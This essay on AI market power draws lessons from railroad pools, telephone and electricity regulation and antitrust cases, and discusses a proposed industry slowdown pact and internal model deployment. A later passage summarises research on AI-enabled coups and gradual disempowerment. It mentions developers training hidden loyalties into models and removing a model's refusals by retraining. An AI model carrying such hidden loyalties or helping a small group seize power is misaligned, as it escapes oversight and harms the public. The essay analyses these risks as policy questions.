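Current American inquiries into AI mostly concern chips. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open models. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point and a way to hurt competitors (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). A separate investigation, begun under President Biden, covers how Nvidia sells its chips and whether it has pressured buyers. The department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law. It declined to comment on the Hugging Face inquiry but said it would keep prioritizing the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the White House's name for AI.

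The department is also reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured a $20 billion deal with Groq, which designs AI chips, to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. Companies exploited a similar gap in the original Clayton Act, which covered only purchases of another company's shares. Some firms bought competitors' factories instead, until Congress closed the gap in 1950.

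Arm, a British company, designs the basic blueprints that many other chip companies use for their processors, and it now competes with some of those customers in data-centre chips. According to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is using its control of the blueprints against them. This is the current inquiry closest to the essential-facility cases. Arm's customers have spent years building products and software around its designs, so the second element, that competitors cannot reasonably duplicate the facility, is much easier to prove than it would be for an AI model.

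European officials are scrutinising Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to every chip and cloud company, but they may lack the power to review Nvidia's purchase of the company. Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million a year, and the EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU. Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup, also fell below the threshold. The European Commission reviewed it anyway at Italy's request and approved it, but Nvidia went to court to challenge the Commission's power to do so. Bologa expects a ruling in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the EU will find it harder to review purchases of important AI companies with low sales.

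European law is stricter than American law on refusals to deal. In February 2025 the EU's highest court considered Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. It held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app could survive without access, because Google had built the system for outside developers to use. The same reasoning could apply to a dominant AI developer that had opened its model to outside applications. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating Meta for barring competing AI assistants from WhatsApp's tools for businesses. That month Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while it investigated.

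### How long the cases took

| Case | Began | Ruling or settlement | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Securities | March 1902 | March 1904 | 2 years | Holding company dissolved |
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | May 1911 | 4½ years | Break-up |
| AT&T and Western Electric | January 1949 | January 1956 | 7 years | Free patent licences |
| IBM | January 1969 | January 1982 | 13 years | Government dropped the case |
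| MCI v. AT&T | March 1974 | January 1983 | 9 years | AT&T liable, new trial on damages |
| AT&T break-up | November 1974 | January 1982 | 7 years | Split took effect in 1984 |
| Google search | October 2020 | December 2025 | 5 years | Data sharing and limits on contracts, under appeal |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3½ years | Rules on conduct, no break-up |

The government sued Google over search two years before ChatGPT was released. The case took so long that AI had become a competitor by the time the court chose a remedy, and this became a reason for a milder one. Delay would probably be a bigger problem in a case against a model developer, because that market can change completely within a year. Chip design and cloud computing change more slowly, so a five-year case against Nvidia or a cloud company would be more likely to end while its subject still mattered.

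Break-ups have also become hard to win. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies. These were the two Google cases and the FTC's suit against Meta, which the FTC lost in November 2025. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

A lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before the case ends, as seems to have happened with the transistor. Google told Judge Mehta that it had already removed the exclusionary terms from its contracts. Officials can also act much faster against a merger that hasn't closed. The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm for $40 billion, and Nvidia gave up two months later. Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, so the Justice Department still has time to sue or to demand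 conditions. If it wants Hugging Face to stay open to other chip companies, it could put Nvidia's promise into a consent decree, which a judge can enforce, rather than accept a letter, as it did from AT&T in 1913.

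## Agreements among rivals, from railroad pools to AI slowdown pacts

Antitrust law is strictest about agreements between competitors, and the railroads spent decades asking permission to make them. They argued that companies with high fixed costs would ruin one another unless they agreed on rates.

Suppose two railroads connect the same cities. Each carries 1,000 carloads a year and has fixed costs of $12,000, and moving each carload costs another $18, so both break even at $30 a carload. If one cuts its rate to $28 and takes all 2,000 carloads, it makes $8,000 and the other loses $12,000. So the other matches the cut, and both lose $2,000. Each can still gain by undercutting the other until the rate reaches $18, where each loses its full $12,000 in fixed costs. Neither can end the rate war by holding its own rate at $30.

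An agreement to charge $30 would keep both lines open, but nothing would stop the railroads from charging more. If the shippers' next-best route costs $46, the two lines can agree on $45 and each collect $15,000 in rent. The threat of ruin may justify a minimum rate, but it doesn't justify letting the railroads set it.

### How the pools worked

From 1870 three railroads between Chicago and Omaha ran the Iowa Pool. Each kept 45 per cent of its passenger revenue and half of its freight revenue to cover its running costs, and the three divided the rest equally, so a line that took traffic from the others had to share much of the proceeds. In 1877 Albert Fink, who had already organised the southern railroads, helped divide the westbound freight from New York. The New York Central and the Erie got 33 per cent each, the Pennsylvania 25 and the Baltimore and Ohio 9.

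Courts would not enforce railroad pooling contracts, so it was up to the members to enforce them. A railroad that owed traffic or money to the others could refuse to hand it over.

### Six years of the Joint Executive Committee

In 1879 the main eastern railroads formed the Joint Executive Committee to divide the freight, mostly grain, shipped from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Each railroad set its own rate, and the committee's office sent members weekly figures on how much each had carried.

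The economist Robert Porter used these records in *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983). His data covered 328 weeks, from January 1880 to April 1886, and included grain rates, tonnage, and whether the Great Lakes were free of ice and open to ships, which competed with the railroads. Trade papers had reported when the agreement broke down, but Porter also used a model to estimate from the rates and tonnage whether the railroads were cooperating or fighting a price war each week.

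After allowing for the season and other influences, Porter found that in cooperative weeks rates were about 66 per cent higher, the railroads carried about a third less grain, and their revenue was 11 per cent higher. Price wars broke out in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and cooperation resumed after each. New railroads entered the trade, and the committee gave them shares of the traffic instead of fighting them.

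Porter argues that the price wars happened because the railroads could not see one another's secret discounts. When a railroad's share of the traffic fell, it could not tell whether a rival had cheated or shippers had just made different choices that week. Cheating would have been profitable if the members never responded, so they cut rates for a while after any suspicious fall, even if nobody had cheated. On this account, occasional price wars helped hold the agreement together by discouraging cheating.

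The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Porter estimated that the cooperative rate was well below what a single monopolist would have charged. Glenn Ellison reanalysed the data in 1994 and found that shippers responded more strongly to price than Porter had estimated, which would put the railroads closer to full monopoly pricing. Either way, rivals kept up a costly agreement for years without help from the courts, largely because they could watch one another's traffic.

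### From a ban to supervised immunity

After Congress banned pools in 1887, the railroads replaced them with associations that set common rates without dividing the traffic. The Justice Department sued one of these, the Trans-Missouri Freight Association of eighteen railroads, under the Sherman Act. The railroads argued that their rates were reasonable and that unrestrained competition would ruin them. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled against them by five to four. It held that the law made no exception for reasonable agreements, and that the railroads' argument about ruin was one for Congress to consider. The next year the Court struck down a larger association in the East, and many railroads then merged instead.

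In 1920 Congress let the Interstate Commerce Commission approve pools that would improve service or save money without unduly restraining competition. The law did not protect agreements on rates, but the railroads went on setting them through regional committees called rate bureaus. The Justice Department sued the western railroads over this practice in 1944. In 1945 the Supreme Court let Georgia pursue a claim that railroads had conspired to set rates that hurt the state's ports and factories, and said the commission had no power to exempt such agreements from antitrust law.

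Congress created that power in the Reed-Bulwinkle Act of 1948, which it passed over President Truman's veto. The act let railroads and trucking companies agree on rates without fear of antitrust suits if the commission had approved their bureau's agreement. The bureau had to keep records that the commission could inspect, and the commission could later change or cancel its approval. Each member had to remain free to set a different rate on its own.

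The bureaus did some useful work. A shipment that crossed three railroads needed one through rate, which the railroads could not set without talking to each other. Shippers could also see proposed changes and comment on them. But only the carriers voted, and when a member used its freedom to charge less, the bureau often asked the commission to suspend the lower rate.

The best evidence on price comes from trucking. In the 1950s courts ruled that poultry and frozen fruit and vegetables counted as exempt farm goods, which freed the trucks that carried them from the commission's control. The Agriculture Department found that rates then fell by about a third for fresh poultry and about a fifth for frozen fruit and vegetables. Some of the drop came from new truckers entering the business, so the bureaus were not the only cause of the earlier high rates. Still, rates under the commission's supervision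 had evidently been far above competitive levels.

Congress narrowed the immunity in 1980. Railroads could no longer discuss rates for journeys on a single line, and they could discuss the rate for a joint journey only if they could take part in it. The Surface Transportation Board withdrew approval from the last truck bureaus in 2007, nearly sixty years after the original act, which had set no end date.

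### The call to slow down

Railroads argued that none of them could afford to raise rates alone. AI developers now make a similar argument about safety. In a mid-2026 essay, Anthropic's research institute proposed that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Anthropic expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did too, but thought pausing alone would only change who was in the lead.

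Some senators were working on an antitrust exemption before the companies' public campaign. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted any exemption by 18 September.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down how fast it improves its models. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which sells the Grok models, all responded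 favourably.

Altman soon added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies asking for new rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the rules would keep out competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

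### The lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which gives subscribers less for their money. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

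The complaint, which contains no leaked documents, alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance, and cites his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accept that reasoning, a company that openly asks whether a safety agreement is lawful will create evidence against itself.

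The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that they agreed a slowdown would be wise. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs, but companies can work together on safety without promising each other anything about pace.

### After the lawsuit

On 29 September the leaders of the AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. President Trump said the industry would be "self-policing" and called the accord "morally" binding. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan compared the accord to the promises social media companies had made a decade earlier. That week the FTC confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies for deceiving or harming consumers.

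The accord probably gives the companies little legal protection. In a 1940 Supreme Court case, oil companies that had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price said federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. The Court held that informal approval gave no immunity, because only the procedure Congress had laid down could grant it.

The administration has not softened its view of a formal exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. In November he published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

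### Why safety cooperation might need legal cover

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the legal risk of a joint pause. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts generally condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, a promise not to develop or release products. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement.

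Safety may not be a defence even if a court does weigh benefits and harms. An engineers' association banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more generously, since its worst risks fall on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, including suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

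Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources. A federal law already limits damages to actual losses when companies register joint research with the government. This protection could help with shared tests, but a promise to stop training is much harder to describe as research.

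### How a slowdown could pay the leaders

Suppose two developers each earn $15 billion a year from customers after the cost of running their models, and each spends $10 billion on training to keep up with the other, leaving $5 billion. If one cut its training budget to $5 billion, its customers would gradually move to the better model. If both made that cut, neither would lose customers to the other and each would have $10 billion left, while subscribers paid the same price for models that improved more slowly. The railroads made a similar bargain, but theirs limited competition on price rather than quality.

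Arguing about motives won't settle much, because a developer that sincerely feared its own technology would sign the same agreement as one acting out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that slowed the frontier companies down and that the effect of regulation depended on its content (Fortune, 2026).

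A slowdown that bound only the leaders would reduce their lead. The best open-weight models are about four months behind on broad measures, so a six-month pause would give their developers time to catch up, although those who learn from the leaders' models would slow down as they got close. Ferguson's worry about combining an exemption with new regulation is therefore the stronger one, because rules that also held back the followers would let the leaders save on training without losing their position.

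### What an exemption would need

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to withdraw than a law. But it mainly tells companies when the government will sue, and the plaintiffs in the September case were subscribers. Companies that want protection from private lawsuits like that one need an act of Congress.

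The railroad record suggests four conditions for such an act.

| Condition | What happened with the railroads | What a training pause would need |
|---|---|---|
| Public approval | The 1948 act protected only agreements that the commission had approved | An agency finds that a specific danger justifies the pause, and opponents can appeal to a court |
| Open records | Weekly traffic figures helped members watch one another and did little for shippers | An independent auditor reports to the agency, which publishes a summary |
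| Outside parties heard | Shippers could comment, but only carriers voted | Customers, smaller developers and safety researchers testify, and the agency decides |
| An end date | The act had none, and parts of the immunity lasted nearly sixty years | Approval lapses after a few months unless the agency renews it after a new hearing |

The most detailed pause proposal Felstead discusses comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each developer would sign a contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and decides when to pause. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's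 work.

The auditor would help with open records, because developers need to know that their rivals have stopped but don't need one another's prices, customer lists or plans. The exemption should not cover exchanging that information. The published summary would also have to leave out details that could help someone misuse a dangerous ability, so outsiders would rely partly on the agency's judgement.

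Public approval would be harder to arrange, because a developer with a dangerous model might need an answer within days. An agency could approve a pause for thirty days and hold the hearing meanwhile. The agency would need to be independent of the companies and the White House. Khan doubts that the FTC has that independence now, and says its chairman has made clear that the president decides what the agency does.

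The thresholds for resuming work would not be enough to ensure that the pause ends. If the developers controlled the tests, they could keep failing models for as long as the pause was profitable. The agency should therefore have to justify each renewal, and the members should have no say over whether other companies must stop.

The 1948 act gave railroad customers some protection from the group by letting every carrier depart from the agreed rate. An AI pause that any member could leave at will would probably collapse, as the grain agreement did, but one that nobody could leave would leave customers without that protection. An exemption could let a member withdraw after giving public notice and explaining to the agency why it considered its model safe. This would weaken the pause but give the other members a reason to keep its terms reasonable.

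Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the pause itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It did something similar for railroad safety. In the 1880s, coupling freight cars by hand maimed and killed workers. The railroads' car builders agreed on a standard automatic coupler, but cars moved between lines, so a railroad that bought the new couplers gained little until the others did too. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers on all trains in interstate commerce, and the railroads had largely complied by 1900. An inspector could check a coupler by looking at it, but a similar law for AI training runs would first require a test for dangerous abilities that was nearly as reliable.

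## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

### Keeping the best model at home

Most of the older remedies govern sales by setting whom a company must serve, what it may charge, and which customers it may compete with. These rules suited railroads, which earned money by carrying other people's goods. If the farm-town railroad had refused to carry wheat, it would have lost $29 of rent on every carload and gained nothing from its empty cars. Even the railroads that owned coal mines had to sell the coal to profit from it.

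An AI developer can profit from a model it never sells. It can use the model to build the next one and, in principle, to trade shares, influence voters or enter its customers' businesses. The public evidence so far is mostly about research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. According to the legal paper *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI also seems to have used GPT-5.5 internally before releasing it, as Anthropic did with two versions of Claude Opus.

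AI companies may never release some models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on a debate among staff at both companies. The options include keeping future frontier models for internal use, selling narrower products to a few customers, and no longer training stronger models. Neither company has announced such a plan. In a small survey, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them. One participant predicted that companies would keep the large model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it.

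The best outside evidence on the value of internal use comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

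Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, calculates what doubling the pace of progress would require. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If methods normally supply half of it and the contribution from compute stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods take researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, increasing labour alone raises output only by the square root of the increase, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out, and Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Such self-reports may be unreliable, since experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial thought AI tools had sped them up when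 the tools had slowed them down.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August is similar evidence, but less dramatic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude did none of the measured work without people, and that Claude also did the rating.

A developer that keeps a model private gives up revenue that could help pay for its next training run, and chips used for research can't serve customers. But it can sell a good model while using a better one privately to develop its successor.

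This difference strengthens the case for public oversight but makes the older tools less useful. A price cap has no effect on a product that has no price, and a duty to serve doesn't cover a service the company has never offered. If the staff who think the models are unsafe are right, forcing a release could be worse than doing nothing.

Railroad law offers one useful precedent, since from 1906 the Interstate Commerce Commission could inspect a railroad's books without its permission. METR had no such power when it assessed Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator with that power could have read the evidence in confidence and acted on it.

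The law would have to define internal use carefully. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that a company could label its daily use of a model as exempt "research". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) would define internal use by what the model does, such as writing training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can also buy it. That is harder to evade than a definition limited to unreleased models, which a company could escape by selling a few subscriptions.

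### Workers, soldiers and officials

American railroads employed about 1.7 million people in 1910, and the owners could not run trains without them. When railroads cut wages in 1877, strikers stopped freight across much of the country, and some militiamen refused to act against them. In April 1919, about 8,000 telephone operators in New England walked out, shut down most of the region's telephone service and won a raise within a week.

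The Bell System installed dial exchanges, partly because operators had become expensive. This automation weakened telephone workers' power to resist by refusing to work. When about 350,000 of them struck in 1947, people with dial telephones could still make local calls, and the unions won much less than they had wanted.

Two works from 2025 argue that advanced AI could do this to nearly everyone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a few people could seize power on purpose. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow loss of influence that nobody needs to intend. The argument about a small group runs roughly as follows:

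1. Owners and rulers have needed many people to produce goods, enforce orders and run offices.
2. Those people can refuse, which limits what owners and rulers can do.
3. Advanced AI will be able to do most of their work.
4. The AI will obey whoever controls it.
5. Only a few people will control it.
6. Votes, courts, property and foreign rivals will not make up for the lost power to refuse.

If all six are true, a small group could hold power that nobody else could take back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments that rely on AI will outcompete those that keep people in charge, and that institutions will then stop responding to people they no longer need. This argument doesn't require the AI to obey a small group.

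History only partly supports the idea that people's ability to refuse orders limits those in power. Federal troops obeyed in 1877, and again in 1894, when they helped break a national railroad strike. Refusal probably limits extreme orders more than harsh ones. Governments that live on oil revenue need little from taxpayers, and many are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so strong institutions can evidently survive when a government depends somewhat less on its people.

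It is also unclear whether AI can do the work. The METR evidence covers AI research, not policing, soldiering or repairing power lines. However, a ruler would need to replace only the people whose refusal could stop the plan.

An AI's obedience depends on its training. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build models that refuse to help with a coup, as a good officer would. They also worry that a developer could train hidden loyalties into a model and that buyers might never detect them. Anyone able to retrain the model could also remove its refusals. An AI that obeys nobody poses a different kind of danger, on which the history of railroads offers no guidance.

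How few people would control advanced AI depends on how well open-weight models, which now trail the leading models by months, can check the leaders' power. That check would be weaker if the decisive advantage came from a private model or from owning enough chips to run millions of copies.

The most disputed claim is that nothing else would replace the power to refuse. Davidson himself doubts Kulveit and colleagues' version. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people would still own capital, hold office and be able to tax AI's earnings. He expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few people rather than lost by everyone. If AI is well aligned, meaning it does what its users intend, he guesses that universal disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

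Income could become more concentrated if AI replaced wage labour. Suppose a country earns $100, of which $60 is wages and $40 is income from capital. The richest tenth earn 30 per cent of the wages and own 70 per cent of the capital, so they receive $46 and everyone else receives $54. If AI does all the work and all income goes to capital, the richest tenth receive $70 and everyone else receives $30. The other nine-tenths would be no worse off if total income rose to $180, but they would depend on owners and governments continuing to respect their claims to that income.

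Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' treat society as passive. He expects organised resistance, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12 and Hollywood writers struck over AI in 2023, and he expects countries to diverge. This is a good reason to doubt that such scenarios would unfold smoothly. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so they would become less effective as AI took over the work. Votes, lawsuits and protests would stay effective longer.

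*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that anyone predicting disaster from concentrated power must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Those who predict a coup can answer that a few people could act before courts or voters could respond, but those who predict a gradual loss have a weaker answer, because people would have years to notice.

Advanced AI might give whoever controls it something close to soldiers and officials who cannot refuse an order. Of all the differences from railroads, this one adds most to the case for controlling private AI companies, but it is also a reason to be wary of giving that control to a president. The Tennessee Valley Authority gave Franklin Roosevelt dams and cheap power, but it didn't give him the kind of obedience a government might get by taking over the leading AI developer. The case for public control is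 therefore a case for dividing control among courts, legislators and several suppliers.

### Tracks stay put

An Illinois grain elevator could not leave the state to escape its price cap. Foreign owners of railways and telephone networks could not move them out of the country either, though they could bargain over the price when a government bought them out, as Spain did with the American owner of its telephone company in 1945 and Argentina did with its British-owned railways in 1948.

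A country whose businesses rely on an American AI model may have none of the equipment on its soil, so it has nothing to buy or seize. It can also lose access for reasons it has no say in. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

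For the US government, the main difficulty is foreign competition. American railroad commissions didn't have to worry that their rules would drive wheat farmers to Chinese railroads. If a price rule or a heavy testing requirement made American models worse or delayed them, some customers would switch to Chinese models, which are only months behind. Companies can exaggerate this threat to avoid rules, but it is real for ordinary commercial uses. It matters less for rules on companies' secret internal use of their own models, because that use has no customers who could switch.

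Governments can still regulate the data centres and AI sales in their territory. Data centres are as hard to move as power stations, and the United States hosts many of the largest, so rules on chips and cloud computing resemble the old utility rules more closely than rules on models do. The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. This works because the market is too large for most of them to give up, so a small country has much less leverage.

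Bryson, in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, argues that the only really new thing about AI companies and digital platforms is their international reach, because governments kept railways, electricity and telephones national. Bryson proposes treaties among willing governments, which would share taxes from the companies and make decisions that no single country could veto. Members could leave easily, which would make the treaties easier to join but also let companies reward governments that left. Without an agreement of this kind, most countries will have less power over AI than Argentina had over its railways.

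### Nineteen years and nine years

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created a commission to regulate railroads, but Congress did not give it effective power over maximum rates until 1906, nineteen years later. The break-up of AT&T took effect in January 1984, a little over nine years after the Justice Department sued the company in November 1974. ChatGPT, by comparison, has been available for four years.

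Railroad track and telephone exchanges changed slowly enough for a late remedy to be useful. In 1906, farm towns still had their railroads and still needed lower rates. In AI, the computing power needed to match a given model has halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years and to less than a ten-thousandth over a case as long as AT&T's. The trend may not last that long, but well before then a court order about a particular model would be irrelevant and the chips it had run on would be obsolete.

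If METR's estimate is right, the problem is growing. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, within a year. That claim goes much further than the doubling and assumes that no new obstacle appears. Still, the possibility is hard to dismiss because, according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year.

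Governments can act faster than the two famous cases suggest. The Northern Securities case took two years, while the export controls on Anthropic took effect almost immediately. But Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than a law. The suspended customers had no hearing, and informal talks determined when they regained access.

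States have again moved before Congress, as they did with railroads in the 1870s. Laws in California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will soon require independent audits. Some company leaders prefer an industry-run regulator like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to a federal agency. An AI version could start quickly, but it might do little without similar laws and federal oversight.

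The speed of change in AI is a strong argument against price formulas and long lawsuits over particular products, but it strengthens the case for powers that regulators already hold when a dispute begins, such as the power to inspect or to issue a temporary order to keep a customer connected.

### Three cases chosen for their outcome

Railroads, electricity and the telephone are in this comparison because a few companies came to control each of them. These three cases therefore can't show how often general-purpose technologies lead to monopoly. Even if only one such technology in ten did, a sample chosen this way would contain only monopolies.

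The cases are not fully independent either. All three are American, and bankers connected with J. P. Morgan were involved in each. Congress also modelled telephone law on railroad law, so similar results in the two industries are weaker evidence than similar results under independently developed laws.

Looking at the wider set of general-purpose technologies, including the steam engine, the car and the computer, gives a more mixed picture.

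| Technology | Where many firms competed | Where a few firms took control |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Engine building, after James Watt's patent expired in 1800 | Railroads |
| Electricity | Many household appliances | Local wires, then holding companies |
| Internal combustion | Trucking | Car making: by 1929 three firms made about three-quarters of American cars |
| Information technology | Personal computers, websites | Mainframe computers, PC operating systems, web search |

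No technology in the table became a monopoly from end to end. Control became concentrated where customers needed a particular network or standard, or where production needed enormous scale. New companies could enter trucking whenever the law allowed it, and the number of American carriers more than doubled in the ten years after Congress loosened its rules in 1980. This suggests asking which layer of AI has a bottleneck, rather than whether AI as a whole will become a monopoly.

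Other countries put the same technologies under public ownership. Prussia began buying its main railways in 1879. Their large monopoly profits then went to the state, which weakened one of parliament's checks on the government by giving it an income that did not depend on parliament approving new taxes.

The British Post Office took over nearly all of the country's telephones in 1912. In 1914 Britain had about two telephones for every hundred people, roughly the same as Germany, whose network was also public. Sweden, where a private company had competed with the state in Stockholm, had about four, and the United States had about ten. The American lead doesn't prove that private monopoly worked better, because Americans were richer and the lead owed something to the years of rivalry between Bell and the independent companies.

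In British electricity, by contrast, the problem was too little coordination, and a public monopoly over the main lines helped to solve it. In the 1920s Britain had hundreds of small suppliers and expensive power. A public board created in 1926 built a national grid and bought electricity from the cheapest stations, which closed much of the gap with American practice within about ten years.

Comparison with Britain indicates that American railroads would have lost a lot of freight to trucks under almost any rules. Critics blame federal price control for the losses, but Britain's nationalised railways lost even more. Their share of freight fell from about two-fifths in the early 1950s to about a tenth by 1980. The sharp fall in American rail costs after 1980 still suggests that regulation had done harm.

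The strongest remaining evidence comes from within each case. Bell's return collapsed after its patents expired, and invention in its fields rose after the break-up. Neither finding depends on how many other industries became monopolies. Together with the railroad examples, they support the claim that if a company controls something its customers can't avoid, it will usually charge for it and will try to stop others from building a way around it. The three cases provide much less evidence about whether AI will contain such a bottleneck, and almost none about a company that is its own most valuable customer.
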